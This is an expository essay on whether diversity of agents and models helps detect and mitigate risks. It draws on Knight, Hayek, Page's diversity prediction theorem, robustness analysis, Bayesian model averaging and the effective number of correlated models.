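# Diversity of agents as a hedge against model failure in detecting and mitigating risks

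## The argument and what it assumes

Model diversity is variation in how the members of a group represent a problem and reason about it. Economists, philosophers of science, forecasters and software engineers have proposed it as a hedge against missing a danger because one person's model of the world leaves it out, since another person's model may include it. People apply the idea to juries, investment committees, flight computers and, recently, groups of AI systems. It is easier to accept than to assess, because the reasons that support it in one setting may not hold in another.

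An *agent* is anything that forms a judgement and may act on it, such as a person, a team, an institution, a program or an AI system. A *simplifying model* is a representation of the world that keeps some features and leaves others out. *Model failure* is a wrong answer caused by what the model omits or gets wrong, rather than by bad luck. For example, rain after a forecast of a 10 per cent chance may be bad luck, but a forecast that misses rain because the model doesn't include it is a model failure.

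A health agency might have a three-person panel that watches for an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease. One member tracks the cases that clinics report, another tests wastewater for pathogens, and the third uses travel patterns to estimate what infected passengers might bring in. The case counter will be late to detect a disease that spreads among people who feel well. The wastewater analyst will miss a pathogen that does not reach the sewers, and the travel analyst will miss one that starts on a local farm.

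The argument for such a panel runs as follows:

1. Every agent relies on a simplifying model.
2. Every simplifying model has cases it cannot handle.
3. Different models fail on different cases.
4. So a group whose members use different models leaves fewer threats unnoticed and unanswered than a single model would.

Few people dispute the first two premises. Mailath and Samuelson (2020), in *Learning under Diverse World Views*, start from a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought it hopeless to reason about every possible history of the universe and recommended using "small worlds" limited to the question at hand. Different people choose different small worlds. To predict a share price, for example, one analyst studies the firm's debts and sales while another studies past price movements, and each mostly ignores what the other looks at.

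Most of the evidence bears on premise 3. Each of the three panel members misses some set of threats, labelled F₁, F₂ and F₃. If an alarm from any one member is enough, the panel misses only the threats in all three sets, which are its *shared blind spot*. The shared blind spot can never be larger than the smallest set, so adding a member cannot make the panel miss more threats. But it can be just as large, in which case the panel catches no more than its best member would alone. A disease that starts on a local farm, causes no symptoms for months and stays out of the sewers would get past all three members.

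The premise could mean only that agents don't all miss exactly the same threats, which is almost trivially true. It could also mean that the threats they miss overlap so little that few escape every agent. The practical value of the conclusion depends on something close to this stronger reading, but agents who learned from the same textbooks and data may well fail together more often than chance would predict (*correlated failure*).

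Even if the premises are true, they do not guarantee that the panel will listen to the member who notices a problem, or that anyone will have a remedy. They also leave out false alarms, which three people with different reasons to worry will usually raise more often than one person would.

### Risk and fundamental uncertainty

If agents could list the cases their models mishandle, they could repair the models or insure against the losses, and they would have less need for colleagues who think differently. The argument that they cannot begins with Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which contrasts a champagne producer with a manufacturer. Nobody can tell which champagne bottles will burst, but the share that bursts is nearly constant, so the producer books the loss as an ordinary cost. The manufacturer must decide whether to expand his factory. He makes an estimate, and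 may even estimate how far to trust it, but he has no set of similar decisions from which to calculate how often such judgements are wrong.

Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like the champagne one, where the spread of outcomes across a group of instances is known. He used "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's, where the situation is so nearly unique that no one can assemble such a group. He treated the difference as one of degree. For the outbreak panel, seasonal influenza is close to pure risk because there are many past winters to tabulate. An unfamiliar disease is close to pure uncertainty, though it will still resemble earlier diseases in some respects.

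Under *fundamental uncertainty*, also called Knightian uncertainty, no one can fully list the possible outcomes or their probabilities in advance. The manufacturer's case is slightly narrower, because he at least knows what he is worried about. Knight also briefly mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected by anyone that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Such events are a problem for the argument, because diversity can't help anyone foresee an event that no agent's model allows for. The argument is strongest for threats that a few agents can foresee and most cannot.

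Agents know about some of their own omissions. The case counter knows that she leaves out wastewater, and in Mailath and Samuelson's account an agent gives a probability rather than a yes or no because she realises that her model is incomplete. Mailath and Samuelson also mention factors whose relevance nobody has imagined yet and factors that the agent feels sure are irrelevant. She cannot list either kind as a gap in her model, because she would already have to think that it might matter.

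Theorists of knowledge have formalized this point. *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) sets out three properties one would expect of an agent who is unaware of something. She does not know what she is unaware of; she is unaware of being unaware of it; and she knows whatever is true in every possible state of the world. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that the standard model of knowledge, which represents an event as a set of possible states, cannot satisfy all three unless the agent is aware of everything.

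Suppose an agent is unaware of some event. Then she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she does not know that she fails to know about her unawareness. But no agent knows about her own unawareness in any state, so this failure to know is true in every state. Since she knows whatever is true in every state, she must know about the failure. This is a contradiction, so she cannot be unaware of any event. The usual framework therefore cannot represent an agent's real blind spot from her own point of view, and an agent who uses it to audit her own model will not find one.

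### Where the argument comes from

Knight had already made observations that could support premise 3. He noted that some people have better foresight in one kind of problem and others in another, and he counted such differences among the facts that allow a society to reduce uncertainty. He concluded that they lead to specialisation, in which uncertain decisions pass to the people best placed to bear them, the entrepreneurs. He did not propose that several people with different outlooks should watch the same thing.

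The economist Friedrich Hayek came closer in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued against central planning because the facts a planner would need exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge scattered among separate people. When a source of tin dries up, a few users learn of it directly. The rest see the price rise and use less, and most never find out why. In his account, the market can act as a whole because its members' limited fields of vision overlap enough for news to pass between them.

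The people Hayek describes, though, differ mostly in what they know and only incidentally in how they reason, and prices pass information between them. A wastewater analyst with a strange reading instead has to persuade colleagues who may not think wastewater matters. Hayek's overlapping fields of vision are also in some tension with premise 3, because agents with little in common are less likely to miss the same things but will find it harder to understand each other's warnings.

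Scott Page, a social scientist, applied the argument to models rather than scattered facts. *Many-Model Paradigm*, an extract from his book *The Model Thinker*, contrasts the classroom habit of finding the one proper model for each problem with the practice of trying many. He writes that models are wrong because they simplify, and that using several can get around the limits of each. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he compared this with machine-learning systems that combine many small rules, and said that many models together provide coverage that any single one lacks. His *Diversity and Complexity* (2011) makes a similar claim about societies and other complex systems, which is that variety keeps more than one response available when a shock arrives. In the same book, he also warns that variety can supply the outliers that tip a system into a large upheaval.

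Takahashi (2026) makes a broad version of the argument in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*. A prediction error is a mismatch between what an observer expected and what happened. Observers have limited attention, computing power, and opportunities to look and act, while the world varies in far more ways than any of them can follow. At any given time, an observer can therefore detect only some of the errors that exist at that time. If everyone in a society watches the same things, errors will build up unseen elsewhere. The society also cannot pick out its best observer and rely on that one alone, because nobody can determine in advance who will detect which error first.

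This is an argument from principle, and the claim about subsets supports nothing beyond premise 2. A thousand observers could all detect the same proper subset of the errors. Takahashi plausibly expects people with different histories to be sensitive to different errors, but only evidence can settle how much those errors differ. He also does not treat diversity as unconditionally good. He thinks that when people cannot make sense of one another's warnings, the warnings can add to conflict instead of leading to correction.

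Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a related case for teams of AI agents. They argue that varied groups search more widely, take longer to settle on a misleading answer and have fewer blind spots, and that none of this depends on the members being human. Their subject is scientific discovery, where one success can make up for many failures. In threat detection, a single miss may be ruinous, so the benefits may not fully carry over.

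### Models, information, values and identity

"Diversity" can mean several things that can vary separately. Differences of information are the easiest to confuse with differences of model, and the outbreak panel has both, since its members look at different data and disagree about which data matter. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the disagreement would survive a long conversation. Disagreement that comes from different models can, but Mailath and Samuelson cite a theorem of Robert Aumann's which implies that people who start from the same prior beliefs and keep exchanging opinions cannot go on disagreeing merely because they have seen different evidence.

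Their simplest example also applies to the panel. Suppose an outbreak requires both infected arrivals and a population without immunity. Each is present with probability one half, independently of the other, so the chance of an outbreak is one quarter. The travel analyst's model contains only arrivals. She puts the chance at one half if infected travellers have come and at zero if they have not. Suppose she then receives a blood survey that settles whether the population is immune, but no news about arrivals. Someone with the full model would move to one half if the population lacks immunity and to zero if it is immune. She stays at one quarter, because the survey has no bearing on arrivals, the only factor in her model.

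Suppose the travel analyst has a colleague whose model contains only immunity, and both conditions hold. The analyst sees the arrivals and puts the probability of an outbreak at one half, and her colleague sees the lack of immunity and does the same. They share their estimates, and neither estimate changes. Together they have enough information to know that an outbreak is certain, but every average of their estimates is one half. Mailath and Samuelson prove that the correct belief will often lie outside the range of the agents' beliefs, as it does here. They also find that averages do better when the agents' models lead them to interpret information in sufficiently similar ways.

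The opposite arrangement, different models with the same information, also has a weakness. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) considers groups of three AI agents that act when two of them agree. If three different models all read the same source of evidence, one fault in that source is enough to mislead the group. If three copies of one model read separate sources, it takes faults in two sources to mislead them, though they remain exposed to any flaw in the model itself.

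Panel members can also differ in their values. Two members could agree exactly on the chance of an outbreak and still disagree about closing the airport, because one of them minds a false alarm more. Proposals often combine differences in values with other kinds of difference. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a plan for an ecosystem of AI systems with different goals, values and approaches. If such an ecosystem proved robust, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

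Identity, such as nationality, class, sex or profession, is related to model diversity but distinct from it. Takahashi treats identity as part of the history that shapes which errors a person learns to notice. On this view, panelists from several countries may reason differently, or they may reason alike because they all took the same epidemiology course. He also insists that the dignity of people who face discrimination does not depend on how useful they are at detecting errors.

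### Four ways diversity could help

Even with the kind of diversity fixed, the argument runs together several mechanisms, and each of them needs its own evidence.

Errors can cancel in an average. Suppose 1,100 people are infected and three models estimate 400, 900 and 1,700. The average is 1,000, which is closer to the true number than any single estimate. This works because the estimates fall on both sides of the true number. If all three models leave out people without symptoms, all three estimates will probably be too low, and so will the average.

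One agent can also detect a risk that the others miss, and averaging their estimates may then hide the warning. If the case counter puts the chance of an outbreak at 2 per cent, the travel analyst at 4 and the wastewater analyst at 60, the average is 22, and an agency that acts only above 50 will do nothing. The benefit of diversity depends on the *decision rule*, which combines several judgements into one, and on how many false alarms the agency can tolerate.

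A varied group may try more solutions once it knows about a problem. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of DNA, where Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints that James Watson and Francis Crick, using different theoretical tools, turned into a full model of the double helix. They also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 result that varied problem-solvers can outperform the individually best ones. Uncertainty about the future is another reason to keep alternatives available. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), several solutions may work equally well now but differ in how well they suit future conditions, and an agent cannot tell beforehand which will turn out best. Both arguments assume that someone can recognise the better solution when it appears, since a group gains little from extra ideas it cannot test.

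Finally, some agents may keep working when others fail. Hayek thought the steady flow of goods depended on constant adjustments like this, with one supplier stepping in at once when another failed to deliver. Nobody has to foresee the failure, so this can help even against an event that no one's model included. But it works only if the agents act separately. If every hospital in a region follows the panel's single recommendation and it is wrong, no hospital will be doing something else, however varied the panel was.

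## Philosophical arguments for relying on several models

An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster does so on the assumption that her own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when the disaster is very unlikely, this assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. If X means that the disaster happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

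P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. It is the only quantity on the right-hand side that the expert reports.

Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment will cause a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 arguments this careful contains a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent when the report's argument is flawed, the possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the overall risk. The overall risk is then about 10,000 times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Refining the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk.

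Both inputs to the flaw term are uncertain. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for each in their example, which gives a risk of about one in a million. They draw on an analysis of biomedical papers for P(not A). It estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. A major safety report probably gets more checking than an average paper, but many flawed papers are never retracted. They have no comparable evidence for P(X|not A), which they call the hardest part to estimate.

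When the reported risk is one in a billion, practically any doubt about the argument behind it raises the estimate, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. For a reported risk of 10 per cent, an unknown flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower, and the correction would be small anyway.

Now suppose a second team reaches the same figure by a different argument, which also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that the risk is one in a billion as long as either argument is sound. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail 1 time in a million. The risk in that case is still 1 per cent, so the flaw term falls to 1 in 100 million, a thousandfold improvement. But if half of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, perhaps because both teams trusted the same faulty measurement, both arguments fail about 1 time in 2,000 and the flaw term is 1 in 200,000.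 The second argument then only halves the risk, and further arguments that rely on the same measurement could not reduce it below that.

In 2008, critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered several arguments that it was safe, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. They first argued that, according to several physical theories, any such black hole would decay at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the Earth's long survival under cosmic rays suggests that charged black holes are harmless. If that were wrong too, either the black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still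 see.

Ord and colleagues think the combination of arguments is much stronger than any one of them, but they add that all the physical theories involved could be inadequate. The second and third arguments also rely on current knowledge of cosmic rays, so one mistake there could damage both. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. With a figure that small, practically all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is flawed.

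An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, ran for five years with a gap in its safety case. Physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the Earth's history without destroying it. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. There was no real danger behind the gap, but it took people with an unusual way of looking at the problem to find it. Ord and colleagues recommend creating such differences in perspective deliberately, with one team that tries to assess the risk objectively and another that tries to demonstrate it.

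### When different models agree

The value of a second argument depends on how often it shares the flaws of the first, which is usually hard to know. The population biologist Richard Levins faced a version of this problem in the 1960s, when he wanted to know whether a result came from the essentials of a model or from its simplifications. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, a method philosophers call *robustness analysis*. If the models all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Schupbach, *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*).

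The standard example is a model of predators and prey. A prey population of x grows at a rate αx, and a predator population of y eats them at a rate βxy. Predators die at a rate γy and increase at a rate δxy from eating prey. Both populations stay constant when x = γ/δ and y = α/β. A pesticide that kills both species raises the predators' death rate γ and lowers the prey's growth rate α, so the balance shifts towards more prey and fewer predators. A farmer who sprays aphids may end up with more of them if the spray also kills ladybirds.

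Biologists call this the Volterra principle. The model behind it makes many false assumptions, including that the prey have nowhere to hide. But Lehtinen recounts in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that modellers later added hiding places for the prey and derived the same result.

In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves very little. If a modeller knows that one of her models is true and all of them imply a result, then the result is true. But if she knows that all of them are false, or does not know whether any is true, their agreement does not prove the result. They also pointed out that models built around a common assumption are not independent.

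Levins replied in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993) that most models are partly true and partly false. Each consists of a common core C and a variable part V, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it might hold in some cases. If C implies a result when combined with each admissible alternative for V, then C implies the result by itself. If the list of alternatives is incomplete, covering more of them still gives more reason to think that C usually implies the result. Sometimes the false assumptions together cover the space of possibilities, and *Idealizations and Partitions* (2021) offers a related defence for those cases.

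This deals with false assumptions in the parts that vary, but a false assumption in the core remains in every model. If all three members of the outbreak panel assume that the disease passes only from person to person, they may all conclude that a quarantine will work, but their agreement is no evidence that the disease spreads only that way. Levins accepted that support for the core has to come from observation. In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Michael Weisberg replied to Orzack and Sober that scientists already have some empirical grounds for trusting the modelling framework they use, and that these grounds lend support to what they derive with it.

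Schupbach asks which mistakes a set of models can rule out, rather than how independent the models are. If n methods each mislead independently with probability p, the probability that they all mislead is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. Real methods are rarely independent. Two predator-prey models may differ in a single assumption, so anyone who learns that one is misleading should become much more suspicious of the other. Comparing them can still be very informative if that assumption was the one people were worried about.

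His main example is the jittery motion that the botanist Robert Brown saw in pollen grains suspended in water in 1827. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then ruled out a life force by testing inorganic material, including a fragment of the Sphinx. The experiments were nearly identical, but each one eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had not ruled out. For the outbreak panel, the right second opinion therefore depends on the suspected error. If cases may be rising only because clinics are testing more people, wastewater readings could settle the matter, while reports from another set of clinics probably could not.

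In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) doubts that this account carries over from experiments to most cases of agreement among models. The motion of molecules can explain why Brown's particles moved, but the fact that a treatment works cannot by itself explain why a computer model predicts that it will work. The explanation must also assume that the models are good enough to track that fact, and models with incompatible assumptions may not all be good enough.

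She illustrates the difficulty with a murder inquiry. In one room, exactly one person saw the crime, and nobody has colluded. If person after person names the same suspect, the detective should grow more confident, because the real witness is increasingly likely to be among those who named him. In another room, everyone has promised to give the same answer, so a second interview adds no evidence. A detective who doesn't know which room she is in can't tell how much the agreement should raise her confidence. Someone looking at a set of similar models often has the same problem. Wendy Parker, writing in 2013 about climate models, observed that people still feel agreement should raise confidence, even though it is unclear how to interpret it. Philosophers remain split over whether agreement among models is evidence, though most accept agreement among varied experiments as evidence, according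 to *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024).

Orzack and Sober returned to the argument in 2025 with McLoone, objecting that whether a model implies a result is a matter of logic. A perfect reasoner would already know it, so learning it could not change any of her probabilities. Lehtinen answers that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. When they derive the result without an assumption they had suspected, they learn that the result doesn't depend on it, and they can reasonably put more trust in the link between the core and the result. He concedes that this gain is not itself empirical and becomes so only indirectly, for example when the same core also produces results that observation has confirmed. This seems right, and it makes agreement among models a weaker kind of evidence than it first appears.

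### One reasoner with all the models

If a second model helps because it may be right where the first is wrong, one careful person could simply use both. *Bayesian model averaging* is a formal way to do this. The reasoner gives each model a weight, which is her probability that it is the true one, and averages their predictions:

P(X) = P(X|M₁) P(M₁) + P(X|M₂) P(M₂) + …

When data arrive, a Bayesian multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model had given those data, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. Ord and colleagues do something similar when they consider that their own paper might be wrong. If there is a 90 per cent chance that one should take a report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is about one in ten million.

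On this view, a panel is a stopgap for people who cannot do the full calculation. A single reasoner could hold the models of the case counter, the wastewater analyst and the travel analyst, and she would not have to persuade anyone. If one of these models is true and she gave it some weight at the start, she will normally settle on it given enough data.

Reweighting models as data come in can make predictions worse when the true model is not in the set. Suppose one model predicts that 10 per cent of infected people will need hospital care and another predicts 40 per cent, while the true figure is 20 per cent. With equal weights, the average prediction is 25 per cent. Then 100 people fall ill and 20 go to hospital. This outcome is about 111 times as probable under the first model as under the second, so the first model's weight rises to about 99 per cent and the average prediction falls to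 10.3 per cent. The reasoner is now more confident but less accurate, and more data of the same kind would move the average still closer to 10 per cent.

She cannot tell from the weights whether both models did badly, because the weights always add up to one and only measure how well the models did relative to each other. To find out, she has to check the winning model directly against the data. If the true rate were 10 per cent, 20 or more hospital cases in 100 would occur only about 1 time in 500. Statisticians routinely make such checks, and a sensible reasoner who saw this result would start looking for a new model.

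She could also include an option for "none of these models", but she would then have to say how probable the disaster is if all her models are wrong, which is again the unknown P(X|not A). An agent who is unaware of a possibility also cannot list it among her models.

A panel is not guaranteed to avoid error either if all its members hold false models. The equal-weight average of 25 per cent was close to the truth only because the two models erred in opposite directions. Several people might still do better than one if the defender of the 40 per cent model refused to concede and looked for the reason so many patients were in hospital. Whether that happens depends on how people behave, which can't be deduced from the mathematics of averaging.

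The arguments so far favour using several models. They favour using several agents only if one person cannot build and weigh the models fairly, and there is some reason to think she can't. Ord and colleagues mention expectation bias, the tendency of modellers to arrive at the answer they wanted. They suspect it affects both advocates of a technology, who hope to find it safe, and protesters, who hope to find it dangerous. A person who builds four models while hoping for the same answer each time may gain little over building just one.

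### Limiting the weight of an uncertain model

Averages are also problematic when one model's estimates are far more extreme than the others'. Holden Karnofsky encountered this problem at GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. His *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that funds research to improve the odds of space colonisation.

*Sequence thinking* means putting every consideration into a single chain of estimates and accepting the result. In his example, the sequence thinker discounts the vaccine charity's estimated benefit by 50 per cent twice. She discounts the space charity's by 95 per cent because the calculation is speculative, and then by 75, 80 and 95 per cent for other reasons. She still prefers the space charity if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and estimates about the distant future can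 easily be that high.

In *cluster thinking*, a person considers what each of several perspectives recommends and weighs the recommendations, limiting how much an uncertain perspective can count. Karnofsky calls this limit "sandboxing". A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. He thinks this protects people from their own mistakes, since a single missing factor can ruin a long chain of reasoning. For example, a drunk person who thinks of a clever argument for jumping from a height should ignore it, however large the promised benefit.

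Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, sketches a mathematical version of the argument. In its simplest form, each model gives a noisy estimate of the same quantity, weighted by one over the square of its uncertainty. Suppose one model's estimate is that a donation will save 10 lives, give or take 10, and another's is 1 million, give or take 10 million. The second estimate gets a trillionth of the weight of the first, so the combined estimate stays at almost exactly 10. Karnofsky later added that the formula assumes the models' errors are uncorrelated, a condition that also mattered for the two safety arguments.

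He also appeals to experience, arguing that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics generally combine several models and stop any one of them from carrying too much weight. But the success of combining probabilities, which forecasters then check against what happened, is not evidence for combining recommendations about what to do, as a cluster thinker does.

The difference matters because a decision-maker who combines forecasts and then maximises expected value loses the limit on any one model's influence. Suppose she gives 99 per cent weight to a model on which the donation saves 10 lives and 1 per cent to a model on which it saves 1 million. The expected number of lives saved is about 10,010, nearly all of it from the model she thinks is almost certainly wrong. Karnofsky's formula gives a different answer because it treats the models as separate measurements of one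 quantity, while the weighted mixture treats them as rival accounts, only one of which is true. The mixture seems to fit many threats better, since a disease, for example, either spreads without symptoms or doesn't. If so, the limit needs a justification other than the success of forecasters.

Cluster thinking is also in tension with the argument from flawed reports. In the example of the one-in-a-billion catastrophe, nearly all the risk came from the possibility that the report was flawed, which had a weight of 1 in 1,000 and a guessed 1 per cent probability of catastrophe. A cluster thinker would limit the influence of such a possibility. Karnofsky explicitly rejects the move from "I'm not confident enough to go below one in a million" to an enormous expected benefit. Ord and colleagues face a similar objection, that their reasoning would make it unsafe even to drop a pencil. They reply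 that where there is no plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. The accelerator case is different because critics had proposed mechanisms for disaster.

Cluster thinking is therefore questionable for detecting rare threats, because it could discount the one analyst who has found something. Karnofsky recognizes part of this drawback. He thinks sequence thinking is better at producing unconventional ideas and that the world needs more of it, and one of the heuristics he believes in is taking precautions against the most threatening risks. He investigates with sequence thinking and usually makes the final choice with cluster thinking.

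### Pluralism in existential risk studies

Researchers who study threats to humanity's survival have argued about whether their field relies on too few models. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider by far the most influential in the field. This approach combines the hope that technology will produce better, posthuman lives with the view that one should maximise total well-being and give overwhelming weight to the distant future. They say that its original definition of existential catastrophe would include a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress.

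Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that judge acts by their results. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unusual view may still be correct, but they argue that it is risky to rely on one such view alone when so much is uncertain. Much of their evidence, though, concerns values and identity. It shows that researchers may disagree with the public about what would count as a disaster, which is a serious complaint, but it does not show that researchers will fail to foresee one.

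Gideon Futerman and 17 other researchers, including Sandberg, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, came closer to the argument about models in their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023). They argued that the evidence in the field is too sparse to single out one approach, so it is prudent to "hedge our bets" and pursue several. They also hoped that disagreement would produce new ideas and that a broader community could build political coalitions. To protect minority approaches, they wanted the power to support research to be spread across the community rather than held by a few funders. They admitted that this would take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

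Some readers on an online forum criticised the statement. One wanted a list of which neglected approaches deserved another look and which should stay neglected. Another said that no signatory really wanted more homophobes or Trump supporters in the field, and suspected that "diversity" meant left-wing environmentalism. Someone familiar with a research centre known for its unorthodox views warned that its most assertive dissenters already crowd out quieter ones. A defender of the statement called the charge of hidden motives false and disrespectful. He agreed that louder voices might dominate, and thought that spreading out the funding would help, though not perfectly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, has also said it supports a pluralistic field.

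The request for a list was reasonable, and the signatories partly met it by naming disciplines such as archaeology, anthropology and peace studies. But they did not say which mistakes of the current approach each discipline might catch, and they cited no case in which a neglected approach had found a danger that the dominant one missed. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether adding archaeologists would provide a different kind of check, like testing inorganic dust after pollen, or a similar one, like testing another kind of pollen.

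## The mathematics of combining estimates

When several models estimate the same quantity, such as the number of people infected, the simplest way to combine their estimates is to average them. How much this helps depends on how large the models' errors are and how strongly those errors are correlated.

Call the true value t, the estimates s₁ to sₙ, and their average c. A model's error is its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth:

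sᵢ − t = (sᵢ − c) + (c − t)

Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − t)² = (sᵢ − c)² + (c − t)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − t)

Now average this over all the models. The last term vanishes, because the distances sᵢ − c always add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

(c − t)² = average of (sᵢ − t)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the models' average estimate equals the average of their squared errors minus the spread of their estimates, measured as the average squared distance from their average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three models estimate 80, 110 and 140. Their average is 110, which has a squared error of 100. The models' own squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their squared distances from 110 are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. Subtracting 600 from 700 gives 100, the squared error of the average.

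Krogh and Vedelsby derived this identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. Machine-learning researchers call it the *ambiguity decomposition*, and Page calls it the *diversity prediction theorem*. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) applied it to seven analysts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick the top dozen new players in 2005. The analysts' squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. The spread of their predictions was 102.9, so the average prediction had a squared error of 34.4, lower than any analyst's. Page's slides apply the identity to a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which Francis Galton analysed in 1907. The squared error of the average guess was 2,956.0 − 2,955.4 = 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, and the average guess by less than one.

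### What the identity does not show

Page concluded that "diversity matters just as much as individual ability" and called this a mathematical fact. The two terms do count equally in the equation, but changing one also changes the other. If a model that estimates 230 replaces the one that estimated 140, the group becomes more diverse, and its spread rises from 600 to 4,200. But the average squared error also rises, from 700 to 5,800. The squared error of the average therefore goes from 100 to 1,600, which puts the average four times as far from the truth.

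Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this criticism with an example in which the spread more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. He also points out that making the models accurate enough guarantees an accurate average, because the squared error of the average can never exceed the models' average squared error. Increasing their spread doesn't guarantee this. The spread can't exceed the average squared error either, so a very large spread proves that the models are, on average, far from the truth.

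Romaniega objects in particular to a lecture in which Page attributed the madness of crowds to like-minded people who are all wrong. A crowd whose members disagree widely can also be badly wrong, if their errors are even larger than their disagreements. But Romaniega acknowledges that Page gets this right in a later book, *The Diversity Bonus*, where Page warns that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals. The disagreement is therefore about how Page has presented the theorem, and Romaniega seems to be right about that. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) gives a version that is safe to use: if two groups have the same average error, the more diverse group has the more accurate average.

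In practice, more disagreement may indicate a less accurate combined estimate. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that the average forecast of professional economic forecasters tended to be further off when they disagreed more, presumably because harder questions increase both disagreement and error.

Spread is useful in practice because a group can measure it without knowing the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose training examples for a group of five networks. At each step they looked at 800 random inputs, found the one on which the networks disagreed most, and supplied the correct answer for it. The networks learned significantly better this way than from random examples. For people who watch for threats, this suggests treating disagreement as a reason to investigate.

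The identity also depends on squaring the errors. The online essay *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* imagines a professor who reveals that every student missed in the same direction, then deducts the square root of each student's error from that student's grade. Suppose two students overestimate by 1 and by 49. They lose 1 and 7 points, or 4 on average. If both hand in their average answer, 25 too high, each loses 5. This kind of penalty suits some dangers, because a sea wall slightly too low may fail almost as badly as one much too low.

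### The effective number of models

The identity describes a single set of estimates after the truth is known. To decide in advance how many models to use, a group has to consider how the models' errors behave over many cases. Suppose each model's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation r. When r is 0, knowing one model's error doesn't help predict another's, and when r is 1, the models always make the same error.

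The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m models had uncorrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many uncorrelated models the correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The *effective number of models*, m, is the number of independent models that would give as precise a combined estimate as n correlated ones. For equally accurate models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so no number of models with this correlation is worth more than 2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit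 for panels of AI judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already called such upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

| Correlation r | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

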